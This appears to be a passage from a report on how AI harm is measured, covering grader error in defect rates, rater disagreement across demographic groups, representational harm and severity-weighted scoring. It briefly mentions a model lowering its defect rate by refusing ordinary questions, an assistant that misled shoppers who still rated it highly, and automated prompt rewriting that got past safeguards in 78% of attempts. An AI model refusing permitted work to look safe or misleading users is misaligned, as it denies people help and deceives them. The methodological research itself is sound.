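*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, found much larger differences between models. The study tested ten models on 809 measures, each describing a good or bad behaviour, and ran six simulated conversations per model for each measure (48,540 in total). The models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the bad ones in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding bad behaviour and 15.9 points for showing good behaviour. The rankings changed with the user's age and the weight given to each measure.

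### What grader errors do to the count

Graders make mistakes, and when harmful outputs are rare, even a good grader can produce a misleading count. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's outputs are truly harmful. The grader catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. For 10,000 outputs, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
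| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The reported defect rate is 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, and 198 of the 288 flags (about 69%) are false. False flags outnumber true ones because most outputs are not defective, just as false matches outnumber true ones in a large mugshot gallery because almost every face belongs to someone else.

This grader is right about 97.9% of the outputs, but a grader that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of them. When harm is rare, evaluators therefore learn little from a single figure for how often a grader agrees with people. They need to know separately how many harmful outputs the grader misses and how many harmless ones it flags. Agreement is more informative when harmful outputs are common, as in ImpactBench, where the majority view of the experts matched the model's grading in 83.3% of the cases they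 reviewed.

If evaluators know the grader's error rates, they can correct the count. Let *h* be the true harmful share, *s* the share of harmful outputs that the grader catches and *f* the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Then

reported rate = *h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

and, rearranging,

*h* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true 1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in *f*. If the evaluators think *f* is 1.5%, they get a harmful share of 1.56%, and if they think it is 2.5%, they get 0.43%. To avoid errors this large, they would have to check a great many harmless outputs by hand.

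Magooda and colleagues say users should treat their counts as a lower bound on the real amount of harmful content, because calling a harmful text harmless probably has worse consequences than the opposite mistake. But whether a count is too low depends on how often each mistake happens, not on how serious it is. In the example, the grader misses 10 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 198 harmless ones, so the count is far too high.

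AILuminate's count is probably too high as well, because its designers tuned the graders to miss as few violations as possible and accepted a high rate of false flags. Ghosh and colleagues say that grader error was the largest source of uncertainty they observed, and that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade.

They reply that the reference system's count is inflated in the same way, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. This is only partly right, because adding similar numbers of false flags to both counts pushes their ratio towards 1. Suppose the grader above marked several systems, and the reference system had a true harmful share of 1% and so a reported rate of 2.88%:

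| True harmful share | Grade it deserves | Reported rate | Reported ratio | Grade it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 2.00% | 0.69 | Good |
| 0.4% | Very Good | 2.35% | 0.82 | Good |
| 2% | Fair | 3.76% | 1.31 | Good |
| 4% | Poor | 5.52% | 1.92 | Fair |

A perfect system and one twice as harmful as the reference would both get Good. Four real systems got Very Good, so false flags presumably make up a smaller part of AILuminate's counts than they do here. But some of the bunching in the middle grades could come from the grader.

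### Whether the count measures harm

Even a perfect grader can only apply the guidelines it has. Under AILuminate's guidelines for specialized advice, graders should check whether a reply on medical, legal, financial or electoral matters contains a disclaimer, but should not check whether the advice is accurate. They can therefore pass a reply that gives the wrong dose of a drug and suggests asking a doctor, and fail one that gives the right polling hours without a disclaimer.

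If the guidelines treated the benefits deadline as legal or financial advice, the answer Rosa, Tom and Irene received would count as three violations. Adding "please check with the benefits office" would reduce the count to zero. Irene might then have phoned the office, but she thought she understood the sentence, so she might well have lost the $800 anyway.

A system can also pass because it is incompetent. In a pilot test for AILuminate, researchers paired pictures with questions, such as a bleach bottle with "Should I drink this?" Ghosh and colleagues report that some open models appeared "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. If such a model gets better at reading pictures, its count of harmful outputs could rise even if its developers have not weakened its safeguards.

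Ghosh and colleagues say that the MLCommons categories apply to hazardous content and were not developed to assess the risk of actual harm. ImpactBench also uses simulated users, so despite its name it measures how models behave, not their impact on humans.

Such gaps are common. The review by Rismani and colleagues sorted its 791 measures by the part of the system they examined, with some measures counting towards more than one part:

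| Part of the system | Share of measures |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
| User's interaction with the output | 25.4% |
| Data or input | 16.2% |

Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. The others give users no stated way to tell an acceptable result from an alarming one. Few of the papers that gave a criterion discussed what threshold would be appropriate. None of the papers discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring, although many harms build up gradually.

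One measure that Rismani and colleagues discuss, the HONEST score, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language, which makes it very close to a defect rate. They point out that the score measures something users would see but does not assess what users experience. They think such counts are useful for finding hazards, as long as nobody mistakes them for measures of harm.

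The review searched for papers on eleven ethical principles and mostly covers systems built for one purpose, so its percentages may not hold for foundation models. But *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in more than 200 safety evaluations of generative systems published between 2018 and 2023. Most of these evaluations assessed outputs in isolation, and few examined how people interact with them.

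Between January and April 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from foundation model companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society groups. Drawing on these interviews and published research, it lists two challenges that apply directly to defect rates: evaluations are not related to real-world applications and harms, and their results are hard to interpret and translate into action. If a chatbot's defect rate falls from 3% to 2%, for example, a regulator doesn't know how many fewer people will get hurt. The interviewees also reported that evaluations do not always change what companies do or which models they release.

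### Harm as a social science measurement problem

Wallach and colleagues' advice to borrow methods from the social sciences rests on the idea that harm, like much of what social scientists measure, is abstract and contested. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People disagree about what counts as harmful, so nobody can count harmful outputs without first choosing a definition.
2. A defect rate therefore measures how often outputs break one particular set of guidelines.
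3. Other reasonable guidelines would give other counts.
4. Social scientists have methods for checking whether a measure captures a contested concept.

Therefore evaluators should use such methods to show that a count is valid before they treat it as an amount of harm.

The first premise is stronger for some categories than others. Readers disagree widely about what is demeaning, but few would dispute that a working recipe for nerve gas is dangerous. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of scoring methods provides good support for the third premise.

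Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, compare the problem to the history of measuring temperature. Early thermometers gave different readings, and attempts to reconcile them led to better instruments and a better understanding of temperature. Harm measures could improve in the same way if evaluators compared their counts with other evidence and revised their definitions.

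They also show how to break a vague harm into parts. For misinformation, a grader can check whether an output is false, but a study with people is needed to find out whether they believe it, and a study of the systems that carry it is needed to find out how it spreads. A defect rate covers only the first part, which is fine unless someone reports it as the amount of misinformation a model causes.

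Validity matters to practitioners as well as to theorists. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job was to test language-model systems for outputs that demean or misrepresent social groups. The interviewees knew of many public datasets and tools, but no more than one or two of them used any given tool. All 12 had rejected some datasets or tools that did not fit the system or setting they had to test. One looked at a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many examples merely contained words about gender.

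Half of the interviewees were uncomfortable with public test sets because a model might have seen the questions in training. Others could not interpret the results. As one put it, "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem. The interviewees volunteered for the study, so they may have been unusually frustrated with existing tools. Even so, people who wanted to use published measures often ended up building their own.

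### Comparing one version with the next

Developers can accept all of this and still defend the defect rate. Magooda and colleagues say that a repeatable count can be used to check whether a fix worked, track known defects over time and compare two systems on the same tests. They do not claim that their counts estimate the absolute risk of harm. A count that is too high by a constant amount can still show whether a system has improved.

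This is a good reply, and the speed of counting outputs strengthens it. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that small changes to an application can alter a foundation model's behaviour unpredictably, including by overriding its safety features. A company that changes its chatbot every week needs a test it can run just as often, and it could hardly commission a new study of claimants each time.

The reply holds only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both versions. Suppose an update to the chatbot halves its true harmful share from 1% to 0.5%, and the grader's error rates stay the same. The reported rate falls from 2.88% to 2.44%, which is the right direction but a drop of only 15%. If the two runs are separate samples of 12,000 outputs, that drop is just large enough to distinguish from chance, but it is too small to distinguish with the 1,000 outputs in a single hazard category.

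Suppose the update also makes the chatbot discuss sensitive subjects in more detail, and as a result the grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless outputs instead of 2%. The reported rate rises to 3.44%, and the developers might cancel an update that had halved the harm. Checking a sample of each version's flags by hand would show that more of them were false, and would take far less work than grading every output by hand.

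A fixed set of prompts also tests only the weaknesses its writers thought of. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study by the company PRISM Eval in which software kept rewriting prompts to get past a model's safeguards. The attacks' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps, and techniques that worked on one system often failed on another. A model updated to block last year's prompts may still be vulnerable to new ones.

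The easiest way to lower a defect rate is to refuse to answer. If the city's chatbot told every claimant to phone the office, its defect rate would be zero, but none of the three readers would learn when the form was due. HELM Safety guards against this by including a test of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and ImpactBench does so by scoring good behaviour separately from bad. A developer comparing two versions by defect rate should at least check how many ordinary questions each still answers.

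## Whose judgement counts when readers differ

A defect rate counts each output as harmful or harmless, even when the people who judged it disagreed. In the data used to train AILuminate's graders, for example, a two-to-one split among raters produced the same label as a unanimous vote. Such disagreement is common with open-ended outputs. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) notes that people judge the same output in varied and even contradictory ways. Evaluators can measure this variation, which may show whom an output could harm.

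### Two replies with the same score

Suppose the city asks 400 people about two of its chatbot's replies. One is curt: "You missed the deadline, so start again." The other is "Immigrants often forget to declare income, so check yours carefully." A quarter of the raters are immigrants, and 30% of all raters call each reply harmful:

| Reply | Immigrants (100) | Other raters (300) | All raters (400) |
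|---|---|---|---|
| Curt reply | 30 (30%) | 90 (30%) | 120 (30%) |
| Reply about immigrants | 90 (90%) | 30 (10%) | 120 (30%) |

Both replies count as harmless under a majority vote. The result doesn't show how large the minority was or who was in it, so the city never learns that nine in ten of the people described in the second reply object to it.

Small panels also hide the difference. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues noted in *DICES Dataset* (2023) that most rating tasks use only three to five people per conversation. A random panel of five would vote each reply harmful about 16% of the time, and about 24% of these panels would contain no immigrants. A panel of five immigrants would vote the second reply harmful 99% of the time, while a panel of five non-immigrants would do so less than 1% of the time.

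### Why raters disagree

Raters may split because some of them made mistakes, because the wording is ambiguous, or because an output would harm some people and not others. A majority vote treats all of these cases the same way. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) recommend better training and checks to reduce mistakes, clearer wording to reduce ambiguity, and deliberation about whose views to include where people really differ.

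Raters can disagree because the output is ambiguous or because their guidelines are. A rater who sees that "the date on your letter" has two meanings might call the chatbot's answer to Irene harmful, while one who sees only the intended meaning would call it harmless.

The DICES dataset has enough ratings to study these causes. For one part of it, Aroyo and colleagues asked 123 people in the United States to judge a chatbot's last reply in each of the same 350 conversations, where other people had tried to provoke the chatbot. They excluded the ratings of 19 people for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

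To find patterns in the labels, Oesterling and colleagues had a language model mark what happened in each conversation, such as the user making a false claim or the chatbot changing the subject. They then fitted a short set of rules to each rater's labels and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

Some raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied well. They misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called such replies safe, but the guidelines were unclear about them.

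Raters also differed by age and education. When a user insisted that the Earth is flat, the chatbot replied kindly and eventually asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennials called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. When the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, college graduates called the suggestion unsafe, and people with no education beyond high school called it safe. Oesterling and colleagues present both cases as differences in perspective, but the disagreement about tea could just as well be a difference in medical knowledge.

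A rule that predicts a rater's labels may not be the rater's reason for them, so the method can suggest causes but not prove them. The causes also overlap. Telling raters whether it is good enough for a model to change the subject would make the guidelines clearer, but it would require taking a side on what counts as harm.

A yes-or-no question can also exaggerate disagreement. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports ratings on a four-point scale for 225 prompts, many of them borderline cases that a strong safety filter had got wrong. When the researchers reduced the scale to safe or harmful, agreement was moderate, at 0.55 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the full scale, raters who disagreed usually differed by only one grade.

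### Measures that keep the disagreement

The simplest alternative to a majority label is the distribution of ratings, the share of raters who chose each grade. It distinguishes an output that everyone finds slightly harmful from one that a few people find extremely harmful. It does not show who those few people are, so the city's two replies would still look the same.

Rates by group do tell them apart. They also show how far an overall rate depends on whom the evaluators hired, because

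overall rate = Σ (group's share of raters × group's rate)

The overall rate for the reply about immigrants is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, or 30%. It would fall to 18% if immigrants made up a tenth of the raters and rise to 50% if they made up half. The rate for the curt reply would stay at 30% in both cases.

However, measuring rates by group requires many raters in each group. Suppose the city flags a reply whenever most raters in any group call it harmful. With four groups of 50 raters, the curt reply would trigger a flag less than 1% of the time. With 30 groups of five, it would trigger one more than 99% of the time, even though every group is equally likely to object. This happens because small groups often produce a majority by chance, and a majority in any one of the 30 groups is enough to trigger a flag.

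A third option is to choose the mix of raters openly. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learns to predict how each person in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system fills the seats at random with people from the dataset who match, and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this many times and reports the median result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

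Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times their share in the original dataset, and the new juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. This shows that the mix of raters affects verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better. The system also predicts each juror's rating instead of asking a person. Its average error for an individual juror was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everyone.

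Changing the jury would not change the expected vote on the curt reply, but the expected vote on the reply about immigrants turns against it once immigrants hold more than half the seats. The city would have to decide how many seats immigrants should have and defend its choice. A majority vote of all raters gives immigrants a quarter of the votes without anyone having chosen that share.

### How much depends on who the raters are

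Newer datasets let researchers check how often cases like the reply about immigrants occur. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a set of ratings of AI-generated images. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) presents ratings of requests people might send to an AI system.

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, larger part | 990 chatbot conversations | 173, in the US and India | 60–70 |
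| DICES, smaller part | 350 chatbot conversations | 123, in the US | 123 |
| DIVE | 1,000 images with their prompts | 637, in 30 groups by age, gender and ethnicity | About 32 |
| PluriHarms | 150 requests | 100, in the US | 100 |

The two parts of DICES together contain more than 2.5 million ratings because each person answered many questions about each conversation. In the smaller part, the raters' majority vote differed from the safety experts' judgement on 34% of conversations. On 30% of conversations, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe, while the reverse happened on only 4%. If a majority vote decides the label, a diverse pool of raters can miss much of what experts would flag.

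Agreement between raters in DIVE was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed. Average differences between groups were small. A Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a White rater, and a woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher score than a man.

Combining demographic traits revealed groups with more distinctive views. Young Black raters agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, while the ratio for young raters as a whole was 1.04. But each image in DIVE has about 32 ratings spread over 30 groups, or roughly one rater per group. That is enough to compare the groups across many images, but not to establish how any of them judged a particular image.

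Some items divided broader groups sharply. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one ethnic group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images concerning bias, Black, Latino and South Asian raters each tended to flag between 24 and 28 that the other raters passed. Two automated classifiers and raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias cases that the diverse raters flagged. The classifiers and trained raters did better on sexually explicit images, where judging harm probably requires less knowledge of a particular group.

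Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for similar splits between countries. They searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and geography. They sorted countries into four groups by whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether they stress survival or self-expression. In most of the datasets they could test, about 10% of items were probably unsafe according to exactly one group.

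One comment asked how long the Roman Catholic Church would take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

The 10% figure depends on a lenient cut-off. For each group, Saakyan and colleagues estimated the probability that most of its members would call an item unsafe. They then multiplied the probability that one group would do so by the probabilities that the others would not. With *H* for the first kind of probability,

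score for group 1 = *H*₁ × (1 − *H*₂) × (1 − *H*₃) × (1 − *H*₄)

An item counted if exactly one group's score was above 0.5. Suppose only two groups of three raters rated an item, and two raters in the first group called it unsafe but none in the second did. The method gives an *H* of 0.69 for the first group and 0.06 for the second. The resulting score is 0.64, so the item counts, but changing one rating could exclude it. With a cut-off of 0.7, the overall share fell to about 3%.

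The rate at which a group judges an output harmful is a useful warning, but traits such as age, education and politics explain little about how any one person will judge it. In PluriHarms, these traits accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits included, while the content of the request accounted for 27%. Li and colleagues point out that the requests were chosen to range from benign to clearly harmful, which limits how much the raters' traits could explain. They also had GPT-4.1 predict each person's ratings on a scale of 0 to 100. Given 100 of that person's own ratings, it was off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 points when given everyone's average ratings.

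Hiring many kinds of raters is expensive, so developers may want to use a language model in their place. Saakyan and colleagues found that four models did not reliably predict the judgements of different cultural groups, though models trained on ratings from such groups could help select items for people to check. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) covers 43,050 samples, but its ratings came from language models and so are not evidence of what people think.

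*Pluralis v0.1* (2026) uses local raters, who judge safety and cultural appropriateness within their own culture and consult written standards in borderline cases. It had 12 raters in India, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. Local raters can catch problems that a foreign rater would miss, but four people are too few to show how much Tamil speakers disagree among themselves.

### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing

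Raters often differ over representational harm, which is harm from how a system portrays social groups. The reply about immigrants is an example because it presents them as careless or dishonest, even though it might cost no one any money.

Corvi and colleagues classify such outputs using speech act theory, which distinguishes between a sentence's wording, purpose and effects. The wording of the chatbot's reply makes a claim about immigrants and gives advice. In saying this, the chatbot stereotypes a group. As a result, someone might check the form carefully, a reader might feel insulted, or a city employee might trust immigrants a little less.

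Corvi and colleagues define three harmful kinds of act. The examples here are made up:

| Act | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Treats a group's members as alike and different from other people, with some trait as the mark of a true member | "Immigrants are hopeless with forms" |
| Demeaning | Lowers a group by setting it apart, without making a trait the mark of membership | "Immigrants are such a nuisance" |
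| Erasing | Ignores differences that matter | "Immigrants never need help that other claimants don't" |

The classification divides these acts into narrower patterns that raters can look for in a text, such as comparing adults to children or denying that a group exists. A pattern can be flattering, as when calling a group "so brave" reduces its members to a single trait. A grader who looks only for hostile language would miss it.

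Corvi and colleagues say that these acts do harm by strengthening an unfair social hierarchy as soon as the system produces the output. Changes in what people believe or feel can come then or later. They contrast their approach with that of Chien and Danks (2024), who define representational harm by its effects on people's psychological states. A stereotype that changed nobody's thoughts or feelings would do representational harm according to Corvi and colleagues but not Chien and Danks.

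Corvi and colleagues' definition is practical because graders can find stereotyping in a text without interviewing its readers. But it assumes the effect that a harm measure should detect. One stereotype that a single reader laughs off probably has little effect. A count of stereotyping acts is better treated as a count of hazards, with separate studies of their effects on people.

### Which stereotype errors people mind

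Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, studied errors in image search. They first asked 80 US adults which of 80 everyday objects Americans associate with women or with men. Only 13 objects, such as handbags for women and trucks for men, were called stereotypes by more than half of the people asked about them. Nobody chose keyboards, although earlier researchers had treated their link with men as a stereotype.

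They then showed 600 people a mock page of search results from a phone's photo album. Some saw results in which the software had wrongly found ovens in pictures of women, which reinforces a stereotype. Others saw ovens wrongly found in pictures of men, which goes against the stereotype, or a neutral error, such as bowls wrongly found in pictures of women. Afterwards, the researchers measured participants' beliefs about women, their attitudes, and how they labelled and captioned new photographs. They found no statistically significant differences. However, a few minutes with one page is a weak test, because stereotypes may take years of repetition to have an effect.

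People did report feeling harmed. In one experiment 100 participants rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 to 9. In another, 300 participants used the same scale to report feelings such as shame, irritation and distress. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for errors that reinforced a stereotype:

| Experiment | Compared with | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
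| 100 people | Neutral errors | +1.06 | +0.18 (not significant) |
| 100 people | Errors against the stereotype | +0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 300 people | Neutral errors | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| 300 people | Errors against the stereotype | +0.25 | −0.34 |

In the larger experiment, women found errors that reinforced stereotypes more harmful, while men found errors that went against them more harmful. The average harm ratings for the two kinds of error were about equal, which hid this disagreement, just as the 30% figure did for the city's replies. The differences are modest on a ten-point scale, and asking people how harmful they find something may prompt them to report harm.

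The men reacted mostly to errors involving things people wear. Both sexes found it worse when the software wrongly identified an item such as lipstick on a man than on a woman, and the effect was stronger among men. Wang and colleagues suggest that the men may have felt their masculinity was threatened, or that the reaction may reflect hostility to transgender people. If so, they argue, developers should give these complaints less weight. But the experiment tested neither explanation, and a developer who guesses at people's motives could easily dismiss the wrong complaints.

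### Should the people affected set the standard?

One side holds that the people an output describes or advises should decide whether it is harmful, because they know things about its effects that others don't. DIVE offers some support for this view, with evidence that asking people to imagine someone else's reaction is a poor substitute for asking that person. Its raters said how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. On average, they expected others to find the images more harmful than they did. If "others" meant people like those in the study, accurate guesses would have made the two averages equal. The differences between groups also shrank when raters guessed how others would react. For Black and White raters, the probability of 57% fell to 53%.

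People outside a group can also see harm where there is none. Truong and colleagues cite research in which measures of toxic language did not account for differences in dialect and flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. Adding raters from those groups could make such measures either stricter or less strict.

Others object that feeling offended is not the same as being harmed. If harm is a setback to someone's interests, a man's brief annoyance at a lipstick label hardly qualifies. This objection justifies giving brief annoyance little weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring how people feel. Wang and colleagues compare the distress from stereotypes to the distress from everyday slights, which can cause substantial emotional strain.

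A stronger objection is that people often don't notice when something harms them. In the shopping experiment described earlier, customers gave top ratings to an assistant that misled them. Irene would probably have called the chatbot's answer harmless because she thought she understood it. Erasure is especially hard to notice because it often involves leaving something out. Ratings from the people affected are therefore good evidence of insult and distress, but a high rating is weak evidence that an output did no harm.

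The remaining objection is that, in practice, a developer has to release one model and a filter has to allow or block each output. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed gave low priority to measuring harms that they had no clear way to fix, and a table of conflicting group rates may not provide one. Gordon and colleagues accept that no classifier can satisfy everyone, but argue that using a majority vote also implicitly chooses whose views win.

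Truong and colleagues offer a way to make such choices explicit. The developer must state what counts as harm or benefit, which differences between people may justify unequal treatment, and which may not. A system is fair if, for any two groups *s* and *s*′,

distribution of harm given *s* and *d* = distribution of harm given *s*′ and *d*

where *d* stands for the differences that may justify unequal treatment. For the benefits chatbot, *d* might be how complicated a claim is, and *s* and *s*′ might be immigrants and other claimants. If distress counts as harm and the ratings reflect it, the reply about immigrants fails this test, because immigrants with equally complicated claims would probably still object far more often. The formula cannot tell the city whether to count distress, but it does force the city to answer the question.

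Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that a filter catches anything any group considers unsafe. This protects minorities, but it can only make the filter stricter. If one group objects to any criticism of a church and another objects to any defence of it, the filter may block discussion of the church altogether.

A chatbot, unlike a filter, can often say something else. "Check that you have declared all your income" gives the same advice as the reply about immigrants without describing anyone. The city can make that change without deciding whether the 90% or the 10% are right. It could not avoid that decision if any honest answer would upset somebody, for example when a user asks whether a government committed a massacre.

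## Weighing harm by severity and against the alternative

A count of harmful outputs gives an output that insults someone the same weight as one that leads to someone losing their home. It also leaves out what would have happened to the person without the output. Evaluators can correct for both problems, but how they do so can change which system looks safest.

### Expected harm and the worst cases

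To calculate expected harm, multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its severity and add up the results:

expected harm = Σ probability × severity

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong, and right answers do no harm.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Errors of severity 1 | 50 | 49 |
| Errors of severity 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Total harm | 50 | 1,049 |
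| Expected harm per answer | 0.05 | 1.049 |

The models are equally accurate, but Model B does about 21 times as much harm.

Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show whether a model's harm is spread across many errors or concentrated in one disaster. If Model C makes 50 errors of severity 20.98, its total harm is 1,049, the same as Model B's, even though Model B's harm falls almost entirely on one person.

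Rare, severe errors are also easy to miss in testing. If Model B makes its severe error once in 1,000 answers, a test of 100 answers has a 90% chance of missing it, and Model B will then look no worse than Model A. Testers would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average harm in the worst few per cent of cases. For the three models it gives:

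| Cases included | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% (50 answers) | 1 | 20.98 | 20.98 |
| Worst 1% (10 answers) | 1 | 100.9 | 20.98 |
| Worst 0.1% (1 answer) | 1 | 1,000 | 20.98 |

Comparing the worst 5% of answers doesn't distinguish Model B from Model C, because that 5% includes all 50 errors from each model. Using a smaller share of the worst answers can distinguish them, but the comparison would then depend on very few answers.

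### Eleven models ranked by average and by tail

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used this measure to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged every reply without knowing which model wrote it: GPT-5.1, and two of the 11 models under test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges scored four dimensions of harm from 0 to 1:

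- bias, including how many groups it affects and how severe it is
- unfairness, such as denying a group access to something
- ethical problems, such as cultural insensitivity
- unreliability about facts and uncertainty

The researchers merged the judges' scores in a way that gives extra weight to the harshest judge. They then combined the dimensions:

combined harm = 1 − (1 − bias) × (1 − unfairness) × (1 − ethical problems) × (1 − unreliability)

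A reply that scores 0.5 for bias, 0.2 for unreliability and 0 for the rest has a combined harm of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. This would be the chance of at least one failure if the scores were independent probabilities, but they are neither independent nor calibrated. The models' worst replies mostly score close to 1, so the researchers use a logarithm to spread them out:

log-risk = −ln(1 − combined harm)

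A combined harm of 0.6 becomes 0.92, and 0.99 becomes 4.61. These are some of the results, with ranks in brackets:

| Model | Average log-risk | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 (1) | 1.689 (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 (2) | 3.782 (3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 (3) | 3.499 (2) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 (7) | 5.286 (7) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 (8) | 5.735 (8) |
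| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 (11) | 8.397 (11) |

The two rankings differ only in the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose averages are so close that the swap may be due to chance. Among models whose averages are within 10% of each other, the largest difference in the tail is about 13%. The paper's tail scores therefore don't support the claim in its abstract that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail and in volatility. gpt-oss-120b is also safer than DeepSeek Chat on both measures, although the paper presents them as a pair whose order depends on the measure.

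The results for separate dimensions are a better reason to look at the tail. Unreliability had the highest average score for all 11 models, but bias contributed most to the worst 5% for eight of them, so a developer who looked only at averages might work on the wrong problem.

SHARP doesn't show that averages are good enough for ranking models. The worst 5% of its 901 prompts is only about 45 prompts, too few to detect a one-in-10,000 disaster. The results also depend more on the prompts, which explained 25.8% of the variation in log-risk, than on the choice of model, which explained 13.9%. As with a defect rate, a model can get a low risk score by refusing to answer.

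### Grading medical advice by severity

SHARP's judges were language models with a general rubric. The medical benchmark by Wu and colleagues has more behind its grades, because physicians rated every action. Their nine-point scale gives both the type of error and its severity:

| Physicians' rating | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Leaving the action out | Severe, moderate or mild |
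| 4 to 6 | None, because the action's value is uncertain | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Recommending the action | Mild, moderate or severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise it drops to moderate.

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a slower infusion with extra medication, but warned her of a high risk of a worse reaction. Wu and colleagues use these as examples of a stronger and a weaker answer.

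The main score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for five actions. Omitting one would be a severe error, omitting another would be a moderate error, and omitting any of the other three would be a mild error. The weights for all five add up to 35.

| Answer | Share of actions included | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out only the most important action | 4 of 5 (80%) | 11 of 35 (31%) |
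| Leaves out the three minor actions | 2 of 5 (40%) | 32 of 35 (91%) |

Without weights, the more dangerous answer would score twice as high as the safer one. The full score combines this weighted share with a second, which measures how much of the advice given was appropriate. Nearly all the models were worse at including what the patient needed than at avoiding bad advice.

The weights are open to challenge. Wu and colleagues chose them because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of models. That is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it doesn't show that one severe error is as bad as three moderate ones, as the weights imply. A model that makes one severe error scores 24 and a model that makes four moderate errors scores 32, so the first looks safer. If a moderate error had a weight of 5 instead of 8, the second model would score 20 and look safer than the first.

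No experiment can find the correct weights, because they express how much people care about different harms. Wu and colleagues accept that the physicians' ratings are subjective and mostly reflect practice in academic medical centres. Patients might disagree with the physicians, just as groups of raters disagree about offensive replies. Evaluators can avoid some of the problem by reporting the error rate at each severity level, which requires a definition of "severe" but no weights.

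Reporting the worst result alongside the average also helps. *IatroBench* grades harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. Across nine scenarios about harm reduction, which means making a risky activity less dangerous, Llama 4 averaged more harm than GPT-5.2 (2.16 versus 1.82). But Llama 4 never scored above 3, while GPT-5.2 scored 4 in one scenario. That 4 probably comes from a single answer, so it justifies rerunning the scenario but not yet preferring Llama 4.

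### Whether unlike harms add up

Wu and colleagues weighed only medical harm. *No-Harm-Jury* also scores psychological harm, economic harm and harm to a person's autonomy. Anyone who combines these scores into a total has to decide how large a financial loss is as bad as a given amount of distress.

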